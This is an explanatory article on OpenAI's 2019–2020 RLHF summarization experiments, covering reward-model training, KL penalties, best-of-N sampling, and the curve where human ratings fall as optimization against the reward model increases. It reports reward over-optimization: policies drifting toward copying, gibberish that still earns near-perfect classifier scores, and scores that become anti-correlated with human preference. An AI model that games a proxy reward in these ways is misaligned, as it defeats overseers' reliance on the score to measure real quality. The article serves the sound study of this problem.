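# How human ratings of summaries rise and then fall under heavy reward-model optimization: the 2019–2020 RLHF experiments

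## How is a summarizer trained on human preferences, and what does optimizing it harder mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare texts the model has written, a second neural network learns to predict which text they will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its texts score higher with the second network. Chatbot developers now use the method widely, but OpenAI worked out much of it in two earlier papers by training models to write short summaries.

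Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the people judging the summaries approved. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. They also deliberately optimized too far, and the human ratings rose and then fell while the predicted ratings kept climbing. Understanding either result requires some idea of what the predicted rating is and what it means to optimize a model harder for it.

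### The two datasets

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), so a public dataset of about 3 million posts includes summaries written by the posters themselves. Stiennon and colleagues reduced it to 123,169 posts by removing duplicates, leaving out forums that a general reader could not follow, and keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They limited the length because a preference for longer summaries can easily be mistaken for a judgment of quality. About two thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships, so the dataset covers a narrow range of writing.

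The other dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites published with them. *Get To The Point* (2017), an earlier summarization paper, reports 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens and highlights averaging 56. Both datasets use the human-written summaries as references.

Highlights are awkward to use as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) examined 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights. In 13, the highlights omitted a key point, probably because their writers assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. Copying the opening of a news story is also a strong strategy. The 2020 team therefore trained on Reddit and used the news articles to test whether the skill carried over, whereas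 the 2019 team had trained on both.

Researchers had long scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, which counts the word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones (*ROUGE*, 2004). The measure is easy to compute but crude, because a summary can share most of its words with a human-written one and still get the facts wrong, and an excellent summary can score badly because it uses different words.

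### From comparisons to a score

The 2020 procedure starts with a model that can already write a passable summary. To produce this supervised baseline, the researchers took language models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, pretrained to predict the next token on a large body of text, and trained them further to reproduce the Reddit reference summaries. This training only teaches the model to match the references, so it may penalize a made-up fact no more than a harmless synonym.

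The researchers pay labelers to compare or score summaries. For each comparison, a labeler sees a post and two summaries of it and chooses the better one. The instructions put the most weight on whether a summary captures the essence of the post, then on clarity and accuracy, and less on brevity and style. Before reading the post, labelers write down what they think each summary means, because a reader who already knows the story tends to miss ambiguities. The summaries come from several sources, including the reference summaries, the supervised baseline and the current policy, which is the language model being trained. The finished dataset holds 64,832 comparisons.

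The reward model turns these choices into a score. It begins as a copy of the supervised baseline with one extra layer, which outputs a single number r for a post x and a summary y. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) )

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore gives the predicted probability that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring summary. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 62% for a gap of 0.5, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. The loss is small when a confident prediction is right and large when it is wrong. It is 0.31 if the labeler's choice scored higher by 1, 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 1.31 if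 the labeler's choice scored lower by 1.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. Labelers should therefore prefer a summary that scores 1 over a reference summary that scores 0 about 73% of the time.

In the 2019 version, labelers picked the best of four summaries, and the model's predicted probability for each was its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four, where r is a summary's score. With two options, this is exactly the formula above. With four, a summary that scores 1 point higher than three equally scored others has a 48% predicted chance of being picked. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to have a variance of 1, so scores in the two papers are not in the same units.

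### Training against the score, with a leash

In the last step, the reward model replaces the labelers. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised baseline and writes a summary, the reward model scores the complete text, and the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. Each 2020 run repeated this a million times. Labelers could not have judged that many summaries, but the reward model can be trained on only tens of thousands of their choices.

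The reward model stayed fixed during each of these runs. Between runs, the researchers could collect comparisons of summaries from the newer policies and fit a new reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had instead collected labels while the policy trained, refitting the reward model 19 times. They worried that a reward model fitted to the original model's summaries would be unreliable on the policy's later summaries.

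Both papers guard against that drift with a penalty as well. In the 2020 notation the policy maximizes, in place of r alone,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

where π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to summary y for post x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised baseline gives to it, and β is the KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become 100 times likelier than the baseline to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so at β = 0.05, the value in the main runs, the summary loses 0.23 from its score. At β = 0.35 it loses 1.6, which would wipe out most leads.

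Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus that keeps the policy exploring varied summaries instead of collapsing onto one type. It also keeps the policy's output close to the kind of summary the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's predictions have some basis. The 2019 paper gives the same two reasons, although its penalty mostly measured distance from the pretrained language model, since most of its policies had no supervised stage.

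The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the baseline is the average of that logarithm over the summaries the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on summaries the baseline would seldom produce. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, describes drawing from a model until the output falls within a chosen subset. The KL divergence of that procedure from the model is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so one nat corresponds to a subset holding 37% of the model's output, five nats to one output in about 150, and ten nats to one in about 22,000. The KL divergence here is for the whole summary, not each token, and it does not measure whether the summaries improved.

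### Two ways to optimize harder

Optimizing harder with PPO means lowering the KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving away from the baseline. The 2020 team trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies against the same reward model with different coefficients. A coefficient of 0.10 left the policy 3.8 nats from the baseline, 0.07 left it 9.4 nats away, and 0.05 left it 19.0 nats away, so halving the coefficient moved the policy five times as far.

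Some of that steepness follows from the ideal solution to the penalized problem. Ziegler and colleagues note that in this solution, each summary's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Suppose two summaries are equally likely under the baseline and their scores differ by half a point, so that labelers should prefer the better one 62% of the time. At β = 0.35, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring summary about 4 times as often as the other. At β = 0.05, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, which turns a slight predicted preference into a near certainty. Real training moves in the same direction but falls short of this ideal. In a test with an artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues measured a large gap after 2 million samples.

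The second way is best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. It draws N summaries of a post from the supervised baseline, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N means harder optimization. Because the method uses only the ranking of the scores, it can also use ROUGE or any other measure in place of the reward model.

Best-of-N's distance from the baseline also has a simple formula, which *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) examines in detail. Each summary the baseline might write for a post has a rank u, the share of the baseline's output that scores no higher. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The slope of that curve, N·u^(N−1), is how many times likelier best-of-N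 is than the baseline to return a summary of rank u. The same ratio appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). For N = 64, the top-ranked summary becomes 64 times likelier, and one from the middle of the ranking is almost never returned.

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the summaries that best-of-N returns. That is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u works out to −1/N. Hence

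KL = log N − (N−1)/N

Sampling a summary at random from the top 1/N of the ranking would give a KL divergence from the original policy of exactly log N. Best-of-N sometimes picks a summary outside the top 1/N, so its KL divergence is lower by up to one nat.

| N | log N | (N−1)/N | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 1.00 | 5.2 |
| 2048 | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.6 |

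The derivation assumes that the N draws are all different. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. They show that the gap can be large, using a model with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats. Summaries of several dozen tokens seldom repeat, so the formula should be close for them, though this is less certain at N = 2048 than at N = 8.

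The distance from the original policy grows slowly with N. Going from 64 samples to 2048 takes 32 times the work and adds about 3.5 nats. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per question, and by the same formula the 19 nats that PPO reached at β = 0.05 would take nearly 500 million. Researchers who want to move a policy a long way therefore use reinforcement learning.

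KL divergence from the baseline is a reasonable measure of how far a single method has optimized, and researchers still use something close to it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines optimization effort as a budget of KL divergence from a reference policy. KL is misleading for comparing PPO with best-of-N, however, because PPO moves farther from the baseline for the same gain. Stiennon and colleagues found that when a PPO policy and a best-of-N policy earned the same average reward, labelers judged them about equally good, yet the PPO policy had the larger KL. Best-of-N changes probabilities only according to score, while a trained policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the score but still add to its KL.

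### Why people still have to rate the result

In the 2020 experiments, a policy's preference score is the share of comparisons in which labelers prefer its summary to the reference summary, written by the Reddit user who wrote the post. A score of 50% means labelers prefer the two equally often. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback scored 61%, while a supervised baseline ten times its size scored 43%. Every policy is compared with the same reference summaries, so the scores are comparable with one another, but their level depends on how good those references are.

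The reward model's score is much easier to get than human ratings, but a rising score stops being evidence of better summaries once the score is the target. In best-of-N, the highest of 64 scores will on average exceed the highest of 8 even if the scores are random numbers. Lowering the KL coefficient likewise raised the average reward of the PPO policies. A summary can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and harder selection produces more of both kinds. In its announcement of the 2020 work, OpenAI called the reward model only a proxy for human preferences, fitted to a small amount of data on a narrow range of summaries. A policy many nats from the baseline may be writing summaries well outside that range.

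Testing on new posts would not expose the problem either. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this point to distinguish over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model scores worse on new examples by the same measure, whereas an over-optimized policy still scores well on them, but the score no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

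So the 2020 team trained policies at a range of optimization strengths and had the labelers evaluate each one. But Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers whose choices trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted those labelers' judgments, but not whether the judgments capture what the researchers wanted from a summary.

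## What happened in the 2019 experiments?

Ziegler and colleagues had reason to distrust ratings from the labelers who had trained their models. Those labelers preferred the main summarization policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. The policy won mostly by copying sentences from the posts. The researchers read the same summaries and thought the human-written ones were better.

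### How the team trained the summarizers

The starting model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It was about 60% of the size of the smaller 2020 model. The team cut each post or article to at most 500 tokens, added the cue "TL;DR:", and let the model continue for up to 75 tokens. After that cue, GPT-2 could write something like a summary, even without special training in summarization.

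To end each summary at a sensible place, the researchers sampled until they got one with a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, then cut it there before showing it to labelers. During reinforcement learning, a summary with no such break received a fixed score of −1, which is one standard deviation below the starting model's average. This encouraged the policies to write summaries of about that length.

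Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied the labelers. The researchers trained separate policies on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 of the labelers' best-of-four choices.

The team collected most of the labels while the policy trained, which it called online collection, and each refit of the reward model used every label so far. Three quarters of the labels still outstanding at the start of training had to arrive by the halfway point of the 2 million training summaries, and training paused if they were late. Scale typically returned labels in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). In an offline variant, all 60,000 choices were among summaries from the starting model, and the reward model then stayed fixed.

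These policies never saw the reference summaries. For comparison, the team also trained a supervised baseline to imitate the references in the full dataset, which is far larger than 60,000 examples. They then created a combined policy by starting from that baseline and running reinforcement learning with 60,000 labels.

The penalty for moving away from the original model was light. The KL coefficient was 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, on a reward scale with a standard deviation of 1. If two news summaries start out equally likely and one scores a full standard deviation higher, the optimal policy under this penalty would write it about 22,000 times as often. On Reddit, a gap of 0.3 gives the same ratio. Even if training fell well short of this optimum, a modest but consistent preference among the labelers could substantially change what the policy wrote.

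### What the labelers preferred

To compare two models, the researchers generated one summary from each for 1,024 test articles or posts. Three labelers chose the better summary in each pair, and the majority decided. The "main policy" below was trained online with 60,000 labels, directly from the starting model.

| Comparison | Reddit: first one wins | News: first one wins |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy vs. starting model | 96% | 91% |
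| Main policy vs. supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Main policy vs. reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Main policy vs. combined policy | 80% | 74% |
| Main policy vs. lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Main policy vs. offline variant | 64% | 65% |
| Main policy vs. 30,000-label policy | 40% | 62% |
| Main policy vs. 15,000-label policy | 79% | 47% |
| Lead-3 vs. reference summaries | 97% | 89% |
| Lead-3 vs. supervised baseline | 97% | 89% |
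| Lead-3 vs. combined policy | 75% | 85% |

Lead-3 takes the first three sentences of the source and needs no training. It beat everything the team compared it with, including the policy trained on 60,000 human judgments.

The effect of more labels is unclear. On Reddit, the main policy won only 40% of comparisons with the policy trained on half as many labels, and on news it lost narrowly to the one trained on a quarter as many. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise. The more likely source of that noise is training, since the researchers noted that separate runs vary considerably and that repeating runs with human labels is expensive. The choice of test posts cannot explain the Reddit result, because with 1,024 posts the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 40% more than six standard errors below an even split. The same caution applies to the gap between online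 and offline data collection, for which the paper gives two Reddit figures, 71% in the introduction and 64% in the results.

ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, ranked the summaries quite differently from the labelers. Averaged over three versions of the measure, the main policy scored 28.7 on news, below the supervised baseline (31.1), lead-3 (31.55) and the combined policy (31.6). On Reddit the main policy was again last of the four and the combined policy first, but the supervised baseline was slightly ahead of lead-3. The disagreement is not surprising, since the labelers had a low opinion of the reference summaries.

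### What the policies copied

The researchers had built no copying mechanism into the model. They counted how many sentences in each model's summaries also appeared in the source, and they themselves checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for statements that the source did not support. The copying figures here are 100% minus the percentages of novel sentences that OpenAI published.

| Source of summaries | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
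|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 1.1% | 3.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Starting model | 3.7% | 8.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3.1% | 16.4% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined policy | 6.0% | 30.4% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main policy | 71.0% | 97.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Reinforcement learning increased copying from both starting points. It roughly doubled the supervised baseline's rate, while the main policy went from copying one sentence in 27 on Reddit to copying about seven in ten. The difference is odd because, before reinforcement learning, the supervised baseline copied about as often as the main policy's starting model on Reddit and twice as often on news. A model's initial copying rate therefore does not predict its final rate, and the researchers do not explain why copying rose less from the supervised baseline.

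The main policy copied selectively, and the team called such models "smart copiers". Its summaries opened with the source's first three words 28.3% of the time on Reddit and 77.6% on news. Those rates fell to 0.2% and 1.4% when the source began with material that no summary should repeat, such as "hey" or "okay" in a Reddit post, or a short label and a colon in a news story. But the starting model almost never copied such openings either (0% and 1.0%), so Ziegler and colleagues concede that they cannot show the reward model learned anything more than to reward copying.

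The main policy did far better than the combined policy on the accuracy check, with 26 correct summaries out of 30 to the combined policy's 11. The samples are small, so the main policy's true accuracy rate could be anywhere between about 70% and 95%, but the gap is still too large to be luck. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of several sentences into something false. The team had judged summaries themselves throughout the project but felt "epistemically uneasy" about reporting the results, and the accuracy check was the only place they published their own judgments.

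Copied sentences can also mislead. In one of the paper's randomly chosen samples, a Reddit user argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong with a set of voting machines, and gives a made-up example in which a machine counts 120 votes and officials report 100. The main policy copied the example without its "E.g.", so the summary presents the invented tally as fact. The reference summary gives the user's point, that neither side knows what the problem is. In another sample, a viewer complains at length about the last season of a television series. The main policy copied the paragraph praising the early seasons and left out the complaint.

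### Accuracy or a shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers that a summary is bad if it includes information missing from the source, but had said nothing against copying. The starting model sometimes copied sentences, and these were accurate, so labelers picked those summaries and training made copying more common.

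That accounts for the main policy's wins over models that made things up. It also fits lead-3's win over the supervised baseline, since an article's first three sentences rarely misrepresent it. It doesn't easily explain why lead-3 beat the reference summaries, by 97 to 3 on Reddit and 89 to 11 on news. The researchers thought the references were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. If so, a labeler who cared about accuracy and the important points had little reason to choose lead-3 so consistently.

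Their other explanation is that labelers took a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether a summary covers the source well, and labelers want to work quickly. OpenAI described the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." This rule predicts that labelers would prefer lead-3 to the references, as they did. It also fits the rest of the ranking, since on both datasets labelers preferred lead-3, which copies everything, to the main policy, which copies most of its sentences, and the main policy to the combined policy, which copies few.

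The shortcut can't fully explain the labelers' choices, though. On news, the main policy copied 98% of its sentences, so a labeler checking only for copying would have had little reason to prefer either it or lead-3. Lead-3 still won 60 to 40. Some labelers must have been responding to something else, perhaps to which sentences the summary contained, since the opening of a news story usually gives the main facts.

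Evidence from the following year weakens the shortcut explanation for news. Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers closely and had them compare lead-3 with the news references. Lead-3 won again, averaging 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality against 5.54. Length explains much of the gap, because the lead-3 summaries were about 50% longer. The researchers estimated that at equal length lead-3 would score 5.68, only slightly ahead. A minority of poor references also widened the gap. Labelers strongly preferred lead-3 in 20 of only 143 comparisons, and leaving out those cases would close about 0.5 points of the gap. Half of the references in those cases had added information, which the 2019 instructions had told labelers to penalize.

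The 2019 set-up may have made this worse. The 500-token limit cut off the end of an average-length article. The labelers appear to have read the shortened version, since the researchers trimmed it back to a line break to make the task more natural for them. Any fact in the highlights that came from the missing part would then have looked invented to the labelers.

The shortcut explanation holds up better on Reddit. The 2020 team found that its labelers rated simple extractive baselines poorly, whereas the 2019 labelers had chosen lead-3 over the reference 97% of the time. But the two groups judged different references. The 2020 team had filtered theirs for length and subject, while the 2019 set included some very weak ones. The reference for a long post about a singer reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler wouldn't need to take a shortcut to prefer three copied sentences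 to that. The 2019 researchers also reported no comparison at equal length, and their policies were learning to write at least 55 tokens.

Online collection made careless labeling harder to catch. Scale screened its workers by mixing test questions, on which trusted labelers had agreed, in with the real ones. All the test questions used summaries from the starting model, so they stopped resembling the real questions as the policy drifted toward copying. Scale also often identified a poor worker only after some of that person's choices had gone into the reward model.

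Ziegler and colleagues ran no experiment to separate the two explanations, for example by telling labelers to penalize copying and training again. Both causes probably contributed, with inaccurate references mattering more on news and labeler habits more on Reddit. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2020 work, the researchers recalled that the 2019 labelers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This was a disagreement about what makes a good summary, so collecting more labels from the same people would not have resolved it.

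### Ratings that did not fall

Human ratings did not fall in the 2019 summarization experiments. Labelers preferred the main policy's summaries to those of the model it started from in 96% of comparisons on Reddit and 91% on news. The problem was that the labelers and the researchers judged summaries by different standards. In 2020, by contrast, the labelers themselves disliked the heavily optimized summaries.

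The team also did not plot ratings against optimization strength. They used one KL coefficient for each dataset and did not report how many nats the summarization policies had moved. The policies trained on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels differ in how much data the reward model had, not in how strongly they were set to optimize against it. During training, the team collected comparisons showing how often the current policy beat the starting model, but they published no curve of these for summarization. Such a curve would have tracked a changing reward model, because the team kept refitting it to labelers' choices about the policy's newest summaries. This refitting should have helped keep the reward model in line with the labelers' preferences, including their preference for copied text.

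The offline variant comes closest to the design of the 2020 experiment, because a fixed reward model had to judge summaries increasingly unlike the ones it had learned from. The offline variant lost about 65% of comparisons with the main policy, and the researchers noticed that its summaries were often inaccurate. But they did not ask labelers to compare it with the starting model, so it is unclear whether its ratings fell below the starting model's or just rose less than the main policy's. Its ROUGE scores were still higher than the starting model's on both datasets.

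The researchers first asked labelers to rate summaries from 1 to 10, which in principle would have been better for plotting a curve. But the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's newer output, and good labelers used the scale differently from one another. The researchers switched to having labelers choose the best of four summaries, which is easier to do consistently but only shows how a summary compares with the other three.

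### What happened without the penalty

The team pushed optimization until the text degenerated, but on a different task and without human raters. Alongside summarization, they trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style, which needed much less data. With 5,000 human choices, labelers preferred the trained model to the starting model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Using four times as many labels made almost no difference, and neither did collecting them online. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) matched the original code's learning curves on these style tasks. The reproduction did not cover summarization, and it used similar public datasets because part of OpenAI's original data had been lost or corrupted.

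To study the method under controlled conditions, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labelers with a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward for a continuation was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive. In tests with a smaller version of GPT-2, letting the policy move further from the starting model increased the reward but made the samples less natural.

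With no KL penalty, the policy produced gibberish. For three unrelated excerpts, every sample the researchers printed was "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily!" When they tried rewarding variety directly with an entropy bonus, the samples differed from one another but made no more sense, with fragments such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both policies averaged a reward of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% predicted probability that the text is positive.

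The classifier gave these continuations nearly perfect scores. They were obviously worthless, and the team did not collect human ratings of them. The result shows that a high score does not guarantee readable text and that varied output alone does not make it readable, so in these experiments the penalty kept the policy writing English. The result does not show at what point between a mild push and no penalty people would have begun to prefer the starting model.

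A bug caused the opposite kind of failure. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write text that labelers would rate as low as possible, while remaining fluent. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

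## What did the 2020 curve show, and how firmly?

The 2019 team saw a policy trained without any penalty turn to gibberish, but did not ask people to rate the stages before that. Stiennon and colleagues collected such ratings in 2020. They expected a reward model fitted to a small amount of data to mislead a policy eventually, but did not know how much optimization that would take. So they trained a range of policies against one reward model, each with a different KL coefficient, and had labelers judge the summaries.

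### How the team drew the curve

The researchers trained four generations of reward models, each on all the comparisons they had collected by then. The experiment used the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the third generation, rm3. They trained it on about 47,000 comparisons, and the final generation, rm4, on 64,832. The policies also had 1.3 billion parameters.

The researchers used PPO to train each policy against rm3 with its own KL coefficient. They calculated two preference scores for each policy, the share of comparisons that rm3 predicted it would win and the share that labelers chose it to win.

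The published plot has a line for each, which Stiennon and colleagues label "RM prediction" and "Actual preference". The lines can share a scale because the reward model's score converts directly into a probability. A summary that scores 3 should beat a typical reference 95% of the time, and one that scores 5 should win 99.3%. The predicted line therefore flattens near the top of the plot even while the score is still rising. As a result, the gap between the lines late in the experiment understates how far the scores had diverged from the labelers' judgments.

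### Where the lines part

The reward model's predicted preference and the labelers' actual preference both rise at first. As predicted, labelers preferred the lightly optimized policies to the supervised baseline where training started. With more optimization, the labelers' preference falls behind the prediction, then declines while the prediction keeps rising. The plot's caption uses the term "overfitting" for this, though researchers would now call it over-optimization.

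Stiennon and colleagues published the curve only as a plot, so there are no exact published figures for the height or position of its peak. According to OpenAI's announcement, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries, which Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Optimizing further meant aiming for scores that almost none of those summaries had reached.

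The 99th percentile also suggests that the reward model overestimated the summaries before the ratings fell. If the references' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 (a guess, since the paper does not give the spread), the 99th percentile would be at about 2.3, and a summary with that score should beat an average reference 91% of the time. The best policy the team kept, which had 6.7 billion parameters and a better reward model, won only about 70%. With a narrower spread the mismatch would be smaller, but the researchers also describe actual preference dropping below the prediction first, and the two moving in opposite directions only later.

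### What "anti-correlated" means here

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model eventually "becomes anti-correlated with human preferences". This is a claim about policies: of two policies on the falling part of the curve, labelers like the one with the higher predicted score less. It does not mean that rm3 gives the higher score to the worse of any two individual summaries. A developer who chose between two such policies by reward-model score alone would pick the worse one.

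An invented example shows why the two claims differ. Suppose policy A's summaries score 2 on average and win 60% of comparisons with the references, while policy B's score 4 and win 30%. Across the two policies, a higher score goes with a lower rating. But if policy B writes two summaries of the same post, scoring 4.5 and 3.5, the first may still be better. The score could still rank summaries correctly within each policy but rank the two policies in the wrong order, because all of B's summaries share a fault that rm3 fails to penalize.

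To measure how well rm3 agreed with people on summaries from an over-optimized policy, the team would have needed labelers to compare pairs of those summaries. The nearest published evidence concerns the final models. When labelers compared two summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the final reward models agreed with them 62% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on such pairs, give or take 6 points, so at that moderate level of optimization the reward models still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler did. There are no such figures for rm3 and the policies at the far end of its curve.

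The researchers did not report a correlation coefficient either. "Anti-correlated" describes the slope of the last part of the plot. Over the whole curve, the correlation could be positive or negative, depending on how many policies the team trained on each side of the peak.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" notes that over-optimization also happens when the target is ROUGE, and that other researchers had seen it in reward functions learned for robots.

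### How far the policies moved

The paper lists six PPO policies with their KL coefficients and their distances from the supervised baseline. Three of them were trained against rm3 and are presumably points on the curve. A seventh, the "KL 250" model, appears only in the plot's caption, which refers readers to samples of its summaries.

The last two columns below spread each distance over 48 tokens, the maximum summary length. A summary's log-probability ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-probability ratios, so dividing by 48 gives the smallest possible average per token. Raising e to that average gives the typical (geometric mean) factor by which the policy is more likely than the baseline to write each token of its own summaries.

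| Policy | KL coefficient | KL (nats) | Nats per token | Likelihood ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early policy, against rm1 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Against rm3 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Against rm3 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Against rm3 | 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, against rm4 | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Final 6.7-billion-parameter policy | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
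| Extreme policy, against rm3 | not listed | 250 | 5.2 | about 180 |

At 19 nats, the policy is on average one and a half times as likely as the baseline to choose each token it writes. This is a mild change if it is spread evenly, but it can also be concentrated in a few tokens. A stock phrase of four tokens, each 100 times more likely than under the baseline, adds 18.4 nats by itself, and the rest of the summary could be almost exactly what the baseline would have written. The same KL divergence can therefore result from a slight change of style throughout or from one new habit.

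At 250 nats, a harmless explanation is much less plausible. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the policy is 180 times likelier than the baseline to write a token, the baseline must have given that token a probability below 1 in 180. The factor of 180 is an average across every position in the summary, and the shift could be less even. But if the baseline had given some tokens a probability of one in a million, it would still take 18 of them, more than a third of the longest possible summary, to reach 250 nats. In the earlier comparison with subsets, 19 nats is like always drawing from one particular 180-millionth of the baseline's output. For 250 nats the fraction is about 1 in 10^108, so in practice the baseline would never write such a summary.

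The extreme policy's coefficient was probably far below the others. At 0.05, a move of 250 nats would cost 12.5 points of reward, on a scale where a lead of 5 points already means a predicted win rate of 99.3%. The three rm3 policies in the list give a rough idea of where it might have been. If the baseline's scores for a post follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the ideal penalized policy is at a distance of

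KL = s² / (2β²)

from the baseline, because weighting each summary by e^(r/β) shifts the whole distribution of scores up by s²/β and leaves its width unchanged. Solving for s gives 0.28, 0.30 and 0.31 for the three policies, which is remarkably steady for a formula this crude. Extended to 250 nats, it puts the coefficient at about 0.014. This can only be a rough guess. Real training falls short of the ideal solution, and scores so far out in the tail are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. It does explain why a modest change in the coefficient has such a large effect: halving the penalty roughly quadruples the distance.

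### The policies the team kept

For the paper's best-known models, the team used the final reward models with a coefficient of 0.05, and labelers rated the results well. The falling part of the curve came from other models.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, and those of a supervised baseline ten times its size 43% of the time. These scores don't compare the two models directly. If labelers' choices follow the same logistic formula that the reward model uses, the scores imply that the small policy would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large baseline. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat the references about 70% of the time.

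Part of the gain came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reported that the policies settled at the longest length the task allowed. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which policies wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero, as if the summaries were equally long. The larger policy's score dropped from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised baseline of the same size.

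Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback-trained policies beat the supervised baselines on all four, with the largest gap on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size.

Reinforcement learning had multiplied copying in 2019 but barely changed it in 2020. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. It was 53% for the smaller policy and 46% for the larger one, compared with 49% for each policy's supervised baseline. The 2019 figures counted whole copied sentences, so the numbers from the two years are not comparable.

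The policies also did well on news articles, which they had not trained to summarize. The larger one averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 4.41 for a supervised model of the same size that had also trained only on Reddit, and 5.54 for the news references. OpenAI added that with length controlled, the policy's summaries rate higher than the references, but that depends on the length chosen. The policy's news summaries averaged 175 characters and the references 314. In the paper's regressions, each extra 100 characters is associated with a score 0.87 points higher for the policy and 0.14 higher for the references. At 314 characters the policy would score about 6.5, but its summaries varied in length by only about 30 characters either way, so this estimate is far outside the data. At 175 characters the references would score about 5.35, slightly ahead of the policy. It is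 safer to conclude that the policy was roughly level with the references on news and well ahead of the supervised model.

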